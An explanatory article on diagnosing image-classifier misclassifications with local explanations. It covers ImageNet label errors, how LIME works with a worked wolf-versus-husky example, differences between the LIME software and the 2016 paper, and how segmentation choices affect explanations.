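# Local explanations of image classifiers and what they show about misclassification

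## Misclassifications and local explanations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell why a network gave a particular answer just by reading those numbers. This makes errors hard to fix, because the right fix depends on the cause. A local explanation describes why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. For pictures, it is usually a coloured overlay that marks the regions that counted towards a label. LIME, introduced in 2016, is the best-known method for producing local explanations.

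### From pixels to a predicted class

A colour picture reaches the classifier as a block of numbers, three for every pixel, giving its red, green and blue. The network turns this block into one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the logits z₁ to zₙ of the n classes into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1:

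pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a classifier with only three classes receives a photograph of an ox near a barn and a fence. The calculation below uses invented logits.

| Class | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| barn | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.69 |
| ox | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.25 |
| fence | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.06 |

The predicted class is "barn" because it has the highest probability. If the photograph's label in the dataset, which is treated as the true class, is "ox", the photograph counts as misclassified.

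The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A lead of 1.0 makes "barn" about 2.7 times as probable as "ox", and adding 5 to all three logits would change neither probability. The probabilities must also sum to 1, so raising one class's logit lowers the probabilities of the others. If the logit for "fence" rose to 3.0 and the other two stayed the same, the probability of "ox" would fall from 0.25 to 0.16. An explanation of a class's probability can therefore differ from an explanation of its logit, even for the same picture.

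Top-1 error is the share of test images whose predicted class differs from the label. Most research on classifier errors measures it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1.3 million images for training and 50,000 for validation, according to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). A more lenient measure, top-5 error, counts a mistake only if the label is missing from the five most probable classes. Each image has only one label, which causes many of the problems described in the next few paragraphs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that labelling every object in more than a million images would have been very expensive.

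Language models that accept pictures can also classify them, but they answer in text, which someone has to match to a class. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave such models the full list of 1,000 class names and found that they sometimes answered with a name that was not on it. One model, LLaVA-OneVision, had an accuracy of 43.4% when all of those answers were counted as wrong, and 52.7% when each was matched to the listed name closest in meaning. It is therefore worth reading such a model's raw answer before asking what in the picture caused it.

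### Checking that the error is an error

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an ImageNet photograph that shows an ox, a barn and a fence but is labelled only "ox". A classifier that answers "barn" is marked wrong, even though the barn is clearly visible. A local explanation would presumably highlight the barn, and the classifier would need no repair. The first step in diagnosing an error is therefore to look at the picture and the label together.

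The best-known attempt to do this systematically is *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022). It reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a three-billion-parameter network, among the strongest of its day, made on 20,000 validation images. Earlier researchers had already listed several acceptable labels for these images. A panel of five examined the pictures and debated their disagreements. In one case, the network had labelled a yellow car with no taxi sign as a "taxi". The panel recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis, and found the same car model and number plate design.

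Of the 676 images, 298 turned out to have correct answers, unclear cases or faulty labels, which left 378 real mistakes. Of these, 64% were confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. Another 14% involved an object that has no ImageNet class, such as a chinchilla that the network called a hamster, and 8% involved an unusual example of the true class. The remaining 14% were what the panel called spurious correlations, meaning that the surroundings fitted the predicted class but the object was not there. A map of influential regions is probably most useful for this last group, which contained 52 of the original 676 images. The panel rated about 41% of the real mistakes as major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong.

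Expert panels are slow, so Peychev and colleagues automated the sorting of errors and ran it on 962 models. Missing labels explained up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors. Their program is less reliable at identifying the causes of the remaining errors. Of the 52 mistakes that the human panel attributed to spurious correlation, the program put only 7 in the same category and left 23 unexplained. Its counts of spurious correlations are therefore weak evidence of how often background cues mislead a classifier.

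Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published a much larger successor, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, in August 2026. They relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch, using seven trained annotators who could consult several models' suggestions. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake, which the annotators identified by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

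The figure for images with several classes is less certain than it looks. Earlier relabelling projects put it between 11% and 22%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that they first set out to label every visible object, even those only a few dozen pixels across. Careful relabelling is not final either. When Kisel and colleagues showed annotators the images on which GPT-4o disagreed with their new labels, they adopted or added the model's answer in about half of the cases.

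How much this matters depends on the classifier. Switching to the new labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%, but barely changed the accuracy of EVA-02, the strongest of the classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels, which went from 91.3% to 91.4%. Training on ImageNet plausibly also teaches a network the habits of the dataset's labellers.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses the new labels to measure how often the label is wrong when a classifier fails. Across the whole validation set, 11.1% of labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among the images that one ResNet-50, a common older network, gets wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's ImageNet-trained classifiers get wrong. A further 26% of those 1,892 images have a correct label but show several labelled objects. It is therefore worth running a misclassified image through a few other classifiers.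 If they all get it wrong too, the label is the first thing to suspect.

Asking a current multimodal model to judge the label is a less reliable shortcut. Guo tried Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong when both rejected it. On ImageNet images that classifiers had misclassified, this joint verdict was right 86% of the time and caught 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, a set of web photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them, it caught only 7% of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

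Some errors come from the list of classes. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), ecologists reviewed ImageNet's 269 wild-animal classes and judged 11.5% of them unclearly defined and 11.9% to overlap with another class. "Tusker" means any animal with tusks, so an African elephant can belong to both classes. Vasudevan and colleagues also found 797 validation images with pixel-identical copies in the training set, each under a different label. A ResNet-50 matched the validation label on 26.9% of these images, and on 40.2% when retrained without the duplicates. The conflicting training labels were therefore part of the cause, and highlighting regions of an image would not show this.

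### What a local explanation is

Once the error has survived these checks, the next step is to find what in the picture produced it. A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all inputs. For a large network, a global explanation is much harder to give in a form that people can follow. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, requires only that a local explanation match the model's behaviour near the input being explained. It also points out that a feature can matter a great deal overall but hardly at all in a given case, and vice versa. A local explanation of one wrong answer is therefore not enough to show how the classifier behaves in general.

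The methods discussed here are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a model after training without changing it. The alternative is to build a model whose workings people can read directly. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) contrasts the two approaches. In an explainable boosting machine, the prediction is an exact sum of contributions from named features, whereas highlighting tools for image networks give what the paper calls "heuristic visualizations". That is a fair caution about the methods below, although claims that a model is readable by design also need testing.

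Post-hoc methods differ in the access they need. Some only submit altered copies of the image to the model and record how the scores change. LIME does this, so it works on any classifier, including one available only through a web service. Other methods need the network itself because they read its internals, such as the activity of its intermediate layers or the gradient, which measures how fast a score changes as each pixel changes.

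Most methods of both kinds produce an attribution map (also called a saliency map or heatmap), an image-shaped set of scores saying how much each pixel or region counted for a chosen class. The ox photograph has one map for "barn", another for "ox" and a third for "fence", so a map shown without its class is close to meaningless. A map of regions also can't show some causes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no particular region accounts for the label.

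An attribution map can be convincing but inaccurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of explanations for language models that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also object to scoring explanations against human-provided correct answers, because a method should be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

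If a classifier mislabels an ox as a barn because of the grass, a faithful map highlights the grass, which looks like a failure of the explanation method. A map that neatly outlined the animal would look better but hide the cause of the error. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) even says that implausible explanations are the really useful ones. This seems too strong, since a map can also look odd because the method is broken, and we can't distinguish the two cases by looking at the map. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful and prefer to ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or kind of input.

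### Shortcuts and adversarial examples

A shortcut, a common cause of misclassification, is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates one with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned position instead of shape. In a real example, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. Snow behind a wolf can also be a shortcut.

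Ordinary testing does not expose a shortcut, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same cue. A misclassified image may be the first sign that the classifier relies on a shortcut.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered, often invisibly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. For such an image, the usual assumption that something visible accounts for the classifier's answer may be false. The photographs in ImageNet-A are called "natural adversarial examples", but they were selected for their difficulty and not altered, so the term does not include them here.

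### What a diagnosis has to answer

Diagnosing a misclassification starts with the regions that drove the wrong class, which a standard attribution map for the predicted class is meant to show. Why the classifier chose that class over the true one is a separate question. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and note that most methods, and most tests of them, address only the simpler question. Fur, for example, might be good evidence for "husky" without helping to distinguish a husky from another dog.

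One map cannot show whether the same cause leads to errors on other images. Vasudevan and colleagues examined a hammer that their network had classified as a shovel. They retrieved the ten training images most similar to it, and all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors. No other hammer in the validation set stood upright or was outdoors. This suggests that the pose and setting caused the error. If so, the network should also misclassify other hammers photographed that way, which anyone could test.

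The right fix depends on those answers. A wrong label needs correcting, a shortcut may call for different training images, and a one-off may not be worth the effort. But among the 378 real mistakes, most of the confused pairs of classes appeared only once or twice, and the most frequent, such as American chameleon and green lizard, appeared five times each. Vasudevan and colleagues concluded that cleaning or adding data for a handful of classes would not remove a large fraction of the errors.

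## How LIME explains one prediction

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, estimates which regions of an image a prediction depends on by hiding parts of the image and recording how the classifier's output changes. The 2016 blog post *LIME* illustrates the method with text. It deletes words from the sentence "I hate this movie" to get fragments such as "I hate movie" and "I this movie", then runs the classifier on each fragment. If the output depends mostly on whether "hate" is still there, that word explains the prediction. With a photograph, LIME hides patches instead of deleting words.

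### The procedure

LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and treats each one as a single unit. This leaves far fewer units to analyse. In slides for a 2022 talk, *What does LIME really see in images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui show a photograph made up of 268,203 input values, which LIME divides into 65 superpixels.

LIME then draws random masks. A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per region, in which 1 means "keep" and 0 means "hide". With 65 regions there are 2⁶⁵ possible masks, about 37 billion billion, so LIME can try only a tiny sample of them.

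LIME then fills in the regions that each mask hides, because the classifier needs a complete image as input. The fill can be grey, black or the region's average colour, and this choice can change the explanation considerably.

LIME runs the classifier on every altered picture and records the probability of one chosen class, such as the wrong class that the classifier picked. This is the slowest step. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a Google image network. Explaining one prediction of a random forest, a much faster kind of classifier, took them under three seconds on a laptop, even with 5,000 samples. The running time depends on the speed of the classifier and the number of samples, but not on the size of the dataset.

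LIME gives more weight to altered pictures that are closer to the original. It then fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the classifier's probability from the mask alone. The surrogate is usually linear, which means it starts from a constant and adds one coefficient for each region that the mask keeps. A region's coefficient is positive if the region raised the probability of the chosen class and negative if it lowered it. LIME then highlights the regions with the largest positive coefficients.

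Each coefficient is roughly a change in probability. The blog post describes a classifier that gave a message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, partly because of the words "Host" (coefficient 0.14) and "NNTP" (0.12), which are unrelated to the subject. Deleting both words brought the probability close to the surrogate's prediction of 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an image x as the simple model g that solves

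ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the classifier's probability for one class, and G is a family of models that people can read, such as linear formulas or small decision trees. The first term, L, measures how badly g reproduces f near x. The second term, Ω, penalizes complexity. Without it, the best surrogate might use hundreds of regions and be as hard to understand as the classifier. If there are several classes, each gets its own surrogate.

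For linear surrogates, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over the sampled pictures z, whose masks are z′:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The weight πₓ(z) comes from an exponential kernel, a function that falls smoothly as the distance D between the original and the altered picture grows:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The kernel width σ determines what counts as near. If σ is small, only pictures that closely resemble the original affect the fit. If it is very large, all pictures count almost equally.

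Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for surrogates that use at most K regions and to infinity for all others. Finding the best K regions exactly would mean comparing every possible selection, and there are about 75 billion ways to choose 10 regions out of 60, so they use a shortcut called K-LASSO. The lasso is a form of linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. LIME loosens the penalty until K regions have nonzero coefficients, then drops the rest and fits the final coefficients by least squares.

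### How the software differs from the paper

Most of these choices differ in the open-source LIME software. The table draws on the software's documentation, *lime package*, and on *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), a mathematical analysis of the image version.

| Choice | 2016 paper | Software defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | any standard superpixel algorithm | quickshift |
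| Masks | random number of regions to keep, then a random selection | each region has an even chance of staying |
| Fill-in | grey | the region's mean colour |
| Number of samples | adjustable | 1,000 |
| Distance | between the pixels of the two pictures | cosine distance between the two masks |
| Kernel width | adjustable | 0.25 |
| Surrogate | K-LASSO, with K = 10 in the image example | ridge regression on all regions |
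| Display | regions with positive coefficients | the five largest positive coefficients |

Quickshift represents each pixel by five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position, and groups pixels that are close together in this five-dimensional space. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, which shrinks them but rarely makes any of them zero. With 1,000 samples and about 100 regions, the shrinkage is slight, and Garreau and Mardaoui leave it out of their analysis.

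The changes to the masks and the distance matter more, because they alter what "local" means. In the software, the weight of a picture depends only on the share t of its regions that the mask hides:

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 × 0.25²))

A picture's weight does not depend on which regions are hidden or how large they are, so hiding a small patch of sky lowers the weight as much as hiding the animal's face.

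Because each region has an even chance of being hidden, nearly all samples are also far from the original. With 100 regions, about 96% of the masks hide between 40 and 60 of them. The software includes the unaltered image as its first sample, but almost none of the other 999 come close to it. The weights do little to correct this, since they fall only from 0.67 when 40% of the regions are hidden to 0.34 when 60% are. The explanation therefore mostly describes how the classifier responds to versions of the photograph with about half the regions hidden. The paper's sampling method, unlike the software's, produces some nearly complete pictures because it first picks at random how many regions to keep.

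Two defaults can mislead someone studying an error. The software explains only the five most probable classes, so if the true class ranks lower, the user has to request it. It also highlights only regions with positive coefficients, however small. A region with a coefficient of 0.001 can look as important as one with 0.6, and regions that counted against the class do not appear.

### An example with three regions

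Suppose a classifier that knows only "wolf" and "husky" receives a photograph of a husky in the snow and gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9. The photograph has three regions: the snow S, the dog's head H and a tree T. Each letter equals 1 if the mask keeps the region and 0 if it hides it. In this invented example, the classifier follows an exact formula:

P(wolf) = 0.1 + 0.6S + 0.1H + 0.1SH

The last term adds 0.1 only if both the snow and the head are visible. The tree has no effect. LIME does not have access to this formula and can only run the classifier on altered pictures. Three regions give eight masks, so LIME can try them all. The table also lists the predictions of the surrogate derived below.

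| S | H | T | Classifier | Surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.075 | +0.025 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.075 | +0.025 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.225 | −0.025 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.225 | −0.025 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.725 | −0.025 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.725 | −0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.875 | +0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.875 | +0.025 |

If all eight masks have equal weight, the least-squares coefficient of a region is simply the average probability with the region visible minus the average with it hidden:

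- Snow: (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65
- Head: (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.7)/4 = 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15
- Tree: (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9)/4 − (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475 − 0.475 = 0

The constant makes the surrogate's average match the classifier's average of 0.475. Each region is visible in half of the masks, so the constant is 0.475 − 0.65/2 − 0.15/2 = 0.075. The surrogate is therefore

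g = 0.075 + 0.65S + 0.15H

For the full photograph, the linear formula predicts 0.075 + 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.875, slightly below the true 0.9. The formula has no term for the extra 0.1 that the snow and the head contribute when both are visible, so least squares adds half of it to each region's weight and lowers the constant by 0.025 to compensate.

R-squared (R²) measures how much of the variation in the classifier's output the surrogate reproduces. A perfect fit scores 1, and a surrogate that always predicts the average scores 0. All eight errors in the table are 0.025 in size, so their squares add up to 8 × 0.025² = 0.005. The squared distances of the classifier's eight probabilities from their average add up to 0.895. R² is therefore 1 − 0.005/0.895, or about 0.99.

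The software's default weights change the result a little. They are 1 for the full photograph, 0.76 with one region hidden, 0.24 with two hidden and almost 0 with all three hidden. With these weights and no ridge penalty, the coefficients become 0.68 for the snow, 0.18 for the head and 0.001 for the tree, and the prediction for the full photograph rises to 0.89. Hiding only the snow in the full photograph lowers the probability by 0.7, and hiding only the head lowers it by 0.2. The coefficients move towards these values because the weights are largest for nearly complete pictures.

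In both versions the explanation is right about the main point: the classifier answers "wolf" mostly because of the snow.

### Checking the fit

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can estimate from its own samples how faithful the surrogate is and report this to the user. The software calculates R² and the surrogate's prediction for the original image, but it returns them separately from the highlighted picture, so they are easy to overlook. Both are worth checking before the picture. If the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 and the surrogate predicts 0.4, the coefficients don't explain the classifier's answer.

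A high R² shows only that the surrogate matches the classifier on the masked pictures, with the particular segmentation and fill-in used to make them. The classifier may treat a photograph full of grey or blurred patches differently from a natural one, and R² does not measure that difference.

Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest using the estimate to choose between kinds of surrogate, but leave this for future work. For example, a small decision tree could express "snow and head together", which a linear formula cannot.

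### What the coefficients mean

LIME's samples are random, so two runs on the same image can give different coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that as the number of samples grows, the coefficients approach fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the image and LIME's settings. Their proof holds for any classifier with bounded output, which includes every classifier that returns probabilities.

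The theorem is little help in choosing the number of samples. The number that guarantees a given precision grows with d⁷ · exp(4/ν²), where d is the number of regions and ν is the kernel width. With 60 regions and the default width, this product is above 10⁴⁰. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that their bound is poor when there are many regions or the kernel is narrow. In practice, LIME needs far fewer samples, at least for simple models. On images of handwritten digits, with artificial classifiers and 1,000 samples, the coefficients from five runs were close to the predicted values.

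The formula for the limiting values is complicated in general but becomes simple for a very wide kernel, which weights all samples equally. The coefficient of region j is then

βⱼ = 2 × (average score with region j visible − average score over all masks)

For the snow in the example, this gives 2 × (0.80 − 0.475) = 0.65, as before. The factor of 2 is needed because the overall average includes the masks that keep the region. LIME therefore measures how much higher the score tends to be when a region is visible than when it is hidden. Because this is an average over many combinations of the other regions, it can differ from the effect of hiding that one region in the original photograph.

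#### Adding explanations together

Garreau and Mardaoui also showed that explanations are linear in the model. If a classifier's score is the sum of two parts, its explanation is the sum of the explanations of those parts, apart from sampling noise and the small effect of the ridge penalty. In the wolf formula, the part 0.1 + 0.6S + 0.1H is already linear, so it keeps its coefficients of 0.6 and 0.1. The part 0.1SH adds 0.05 to each coefficient, giving 0.65 for S and 0.15 for H.

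The probabilities of all classes add up to 1 for every mask, and the explanation of a constant is zero for every region. Each region's coefficients therefore add up to zero across the classes, as long as LIME uses the same masks and regions for all of them. In the example, the coefficients for "husky" are −0.65, −0.15 and 0. With two classes, an explanation of the true class adds nothing to the explanation of the predicted class. With a thousand classes, the snow could lower the probabilities of many classes at once, and the explanation for "wolf" would not show which ones.

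#### Evidence that needs several regions at once

To see how LIME handles features that work only in combination, Garreau and Mardaoui analysed shape detectors. These are artificial classifiers that output 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one region, that region gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0, which is the ideal answer. If the shape spans p regions, each region's coefficient falls to about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ for a wide kernel, even if one of the regions contains only a sliver of the shape.

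This gives the regions equal shares of the importance, as they describe, but the sum of the coefficients also falls, from 1 with two regions to 0.31 with five. The last two columns of the next table apply the arithmetic of the wolf example to such a detector, whose true output for the full image is 1 in every row.

| Regions needed together | Coefficient of each | Surrogate's prediction for the full image | R² |
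|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The effect can reverse the ranking of the regions. Suppose the segmentation cuts an animal's head into five pieces, and the classifier adds 0.8 to the probability of "wolf" only when all five are visible. A patch of background adds 0.1 alone. If all samples are weighted equally, each piece of the head gets a coefficient of 0.05 and the background gets 0.1. The map would rank the background above every piece of the head, suggesting that the classifier relies on a shortcut, although the whole head contributes eight times as much. Real networks usually lose confidence more gradually as parts of an object disappear, so the distortion should be milder. A low R² would also indicate that the linear model fits poorly.

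Evidence can also be redundant. Suppose there are two patches of snow, and either is enough for a score of 1. With equal weights, each patch gets a coefficient of 0.5, exactly as it would if the classifier needed both. The two cases need different tests, because hiding one patch removes the prediction if both are necessary but changes nothing if either is enough. The cases differ in the surrogate's prediction for the full image, which is 0.75 if both patches are necessary and 1.25, an impossible probability, if either is enough.

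#### Regions that resemble their fill-in

Garreau and Mardaoui also worked out the coefficients for a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A region's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's weight times the difference between the pixel and its fill-in. If the fill-in looks like the region, these differences are small, so the coefficient is small even if the classifier relies heavily on the region. In the 2022 slides they list this as a general problem with LIME, because hiding such a region hardly changes the picture.

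Snow is especially hard to hide. It is nearly uniform, so a patch of snow filled with its own average colour still looks like snow. The three-region example assumed that hiding the snow removes it from the image, which the default fill-in might not do.

#### Kernel width

The other problem in the slides is the kernel width. Garreau and Mardaoui varied it between 0 and 1 while explaining a prediction of the network InceptionV3, with ten runs at each setting. The coefficient of one region changed sign, so the region seemed to support the class at one width and count against it at another. Because that coefficient stayed within about 0.015 of zero, the result is a reason to ignore the sign of small coefficients but gives little evidence about large ones.

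#### Comparison with a gradient method

Garreau and Mardaoui's exact results cover only artificial classifiers, so they studied LIME on real networks indirectly, by replacing the network with a linear approximation. The approximation uses the network's gradient, averaged along a straight path between the original image and the one with every region filled in. Adding up the resulting pixel scores within each region amounts to another explanation method, integrated gradients.

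Garreau and Mardaoui then compared the five top regions from this approximation with LIME's, using 1,000 images per network. They measured overlap as the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on either list. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. On full-size photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, which corresponds to three shared regions out of five, and about a third for InceptionV3. Random choices among 60 regions would give about 0.05. The linear theory is therefore a rough guide to LIME's output for large networks. Agreement between the two methods also doesn't show that either is faithful, and they did not test that.

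### What LIME cannot express

Some of LIME's limits come from describing an image as a list of visible and hidden regions. For example, its maps would not suggest that Ribeiro and colleagues' "retro" model responds to the sepia tone of the whole picture. By default, the software fills each hidden region with its average colour, which would also be sepia, so every altered picture would still look "retro" and all coefficients would be close to zero. With a grey fill, each hidden region would remove some of the tone, so the coefficients would probably be positive but spread over the whole image.

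A coefficient does not show which property of a region matters. If the snow has a coefficient of 0.65, the classifier may be responding to its whiteness, its texture or its position at the bottom of the picture. Masks also can't add or move anything, so they can't test whether a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because the dog had no collar or stood at an unusual angle.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a second limit, which comes from using a linear surrogate. If the classifier's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no faithful linear explanation. More samples would not help, because the coefficients would only converge on the best linear fit, which would still be poor.

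## Choosing LIME's regions, fill-in and number of samples

LIME's users can choose how to divide the picture into regions, what to fill hidden regions with, and how many altered pictures to test. The software has defaults for all three, but changing them can change the explanation of the same classification. The blog post *A study in LIME* demonstrates this with a photograph of a lime that the network InceptionV3 classified as "lemon" with a probability of 0.7. LIME highlighted substantially different parts of the picture when it was segmented differently, and users cannot tell from the output which explanation to trust.

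### Regions

LIME assigns one coefficient to each region, so if a region contains both a dog's ear and a patch of snow, the coefficient can't show which of them mattered. Smaller regions separate such cues better, but they require LIME to estimate more coefficients and may split an object into pieces that each seem unimportant.

Quickshift, the software's default, produces irregular patches that can differ greatly in size. SLIC also groups pixels by colour and position but uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Its patches are more compact, and the user can set their approximate number. A grid ignores the content of the picture, so it is predictable, but its lines cut through objects.

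Both superpixel algorithms depend on visible colour boundaries. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) report in *LIMEcraft* that automatic superpixels work badly on overlapping objects, noisy pictures and patterns such as zebra stripes. On one photograph of a skin lesion, LIME divided the lesion, the most important part of the picture, into only two regions and the skin around it into much smaller ones. Their tool lets the user outline an object by hand and then divides the inside and the outside separately. When they added strong noise to ten images of handwritten digits, explanations with hand-drawn regions changed less than ordinary LIME explanations.

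Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge that people drawing regions by hand don't outline things they don't expect to matter. This is a serious problem for diagnosing errors, because the shortcut a classifier uses is often one nobody thought of. Hand-drawn regions are therefore better for checking a suspected shortcut than for finding a new one.

#### Regions from a segmentation network

A second neural network can also find objects to use as regions. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduced DSEG-LIME, which takes its regions from Segment Anything (SAM), a network that outlines objects in many kinds of picture. SAM's outlines can be nested, with a car containing its doors and windscreen, so DSEG-LIME can explain the picture in large regions first, then split the most important ones and run LIME again.

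This second pass helped with a picture of a horse-zebra cross, which the network EfficientNetB4 classified as a zebra. The first pass highlighted the whole animal, which hardly explains the choice, while the second highlighted the parts with zebra-like patterns. This is not quite a misclassification, because the network has no class for the hybrid, but the same approach would suit a confusion between two similar animals.

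Knab and colleagues compared SAM's regions with those of four conventional algorithms on 100 images, adjusting the algorithms to produce similar numbers of regions, about 21 per image. Hiding the regions that LIME highlighted changed the classifier's answer on 72 images with SAM, 39 with SLIC and 33 with quickshift. SAM's lead may be partly because its highlighted regions were somewhat larger. But keeping only the highlighted regions preserved the answer about equally often with SAM (77 images) and SLIC (74). When the researchers removed regions one at a time, ordinary LIME did worse with SAM's regions than with SLIC's.

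In a user study, 87 people gave the explanations based on SAM an average rating of 4.16 out of 5, and the next best algorithm got 3.25. This shows that people find explanations that use whole objects more plausible, but not that these explanations are more faithful. SAM can fail completely. It treated a photograph of a hermit crab on sand as a single region, which left LIME with nothing to compare, while SLIC still produced usable regions.

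#### A test on scanned documents

The most detailed comparison of segmentations uses documents, which superpixels fit especially badly because the content is text and layout. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 classes. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three classes the network often confused.

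One study compared quickshift and SLIC with regions designed for documents. Text-recognition software drew a box around each piece of text, and the regions were either these boxes alone or the boxes plus a grid covering the rest of the page. The study filled hidden regions with black and varied the number of samples from 100 to 8,000.

The table gives their average results. Rank agreement compares the order of the regions across repeated runs, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The insertion score is high if the class probability rises quickly as the top regions reappear on a masked page. The deletion score is low if the probability falls quickly as those regions disappear.

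| Regions | Rank agreement | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
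| Text boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Using only text boxes as regions gave the best insertion and deletion scores and came second on the other two measures. Part of this advantage may be an artefact, because this version presumably never hides the rest of the page, so its altered pages look more like real documents. It also can't assign any importance to ruled lines, logos or blank space.

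The plain 4×4 grid, which is drawn without regard to the text, gave the most stable explanations. Much of the stability therefore seems to come from having few regions. Consistent with this, rank agreement fell steadily as the grids became finer, and it was lower than SLIC's from the 10×10 grid onwards.

The table also shows why R² alone is not enough to choose a segmentation. Treating the rest of the page as one region gave the best R² and by far the worst deletion score. That surrogate matched the classifier's responses comparatively well, but the regions it ranked highest were not the ones the prediction depended on most.

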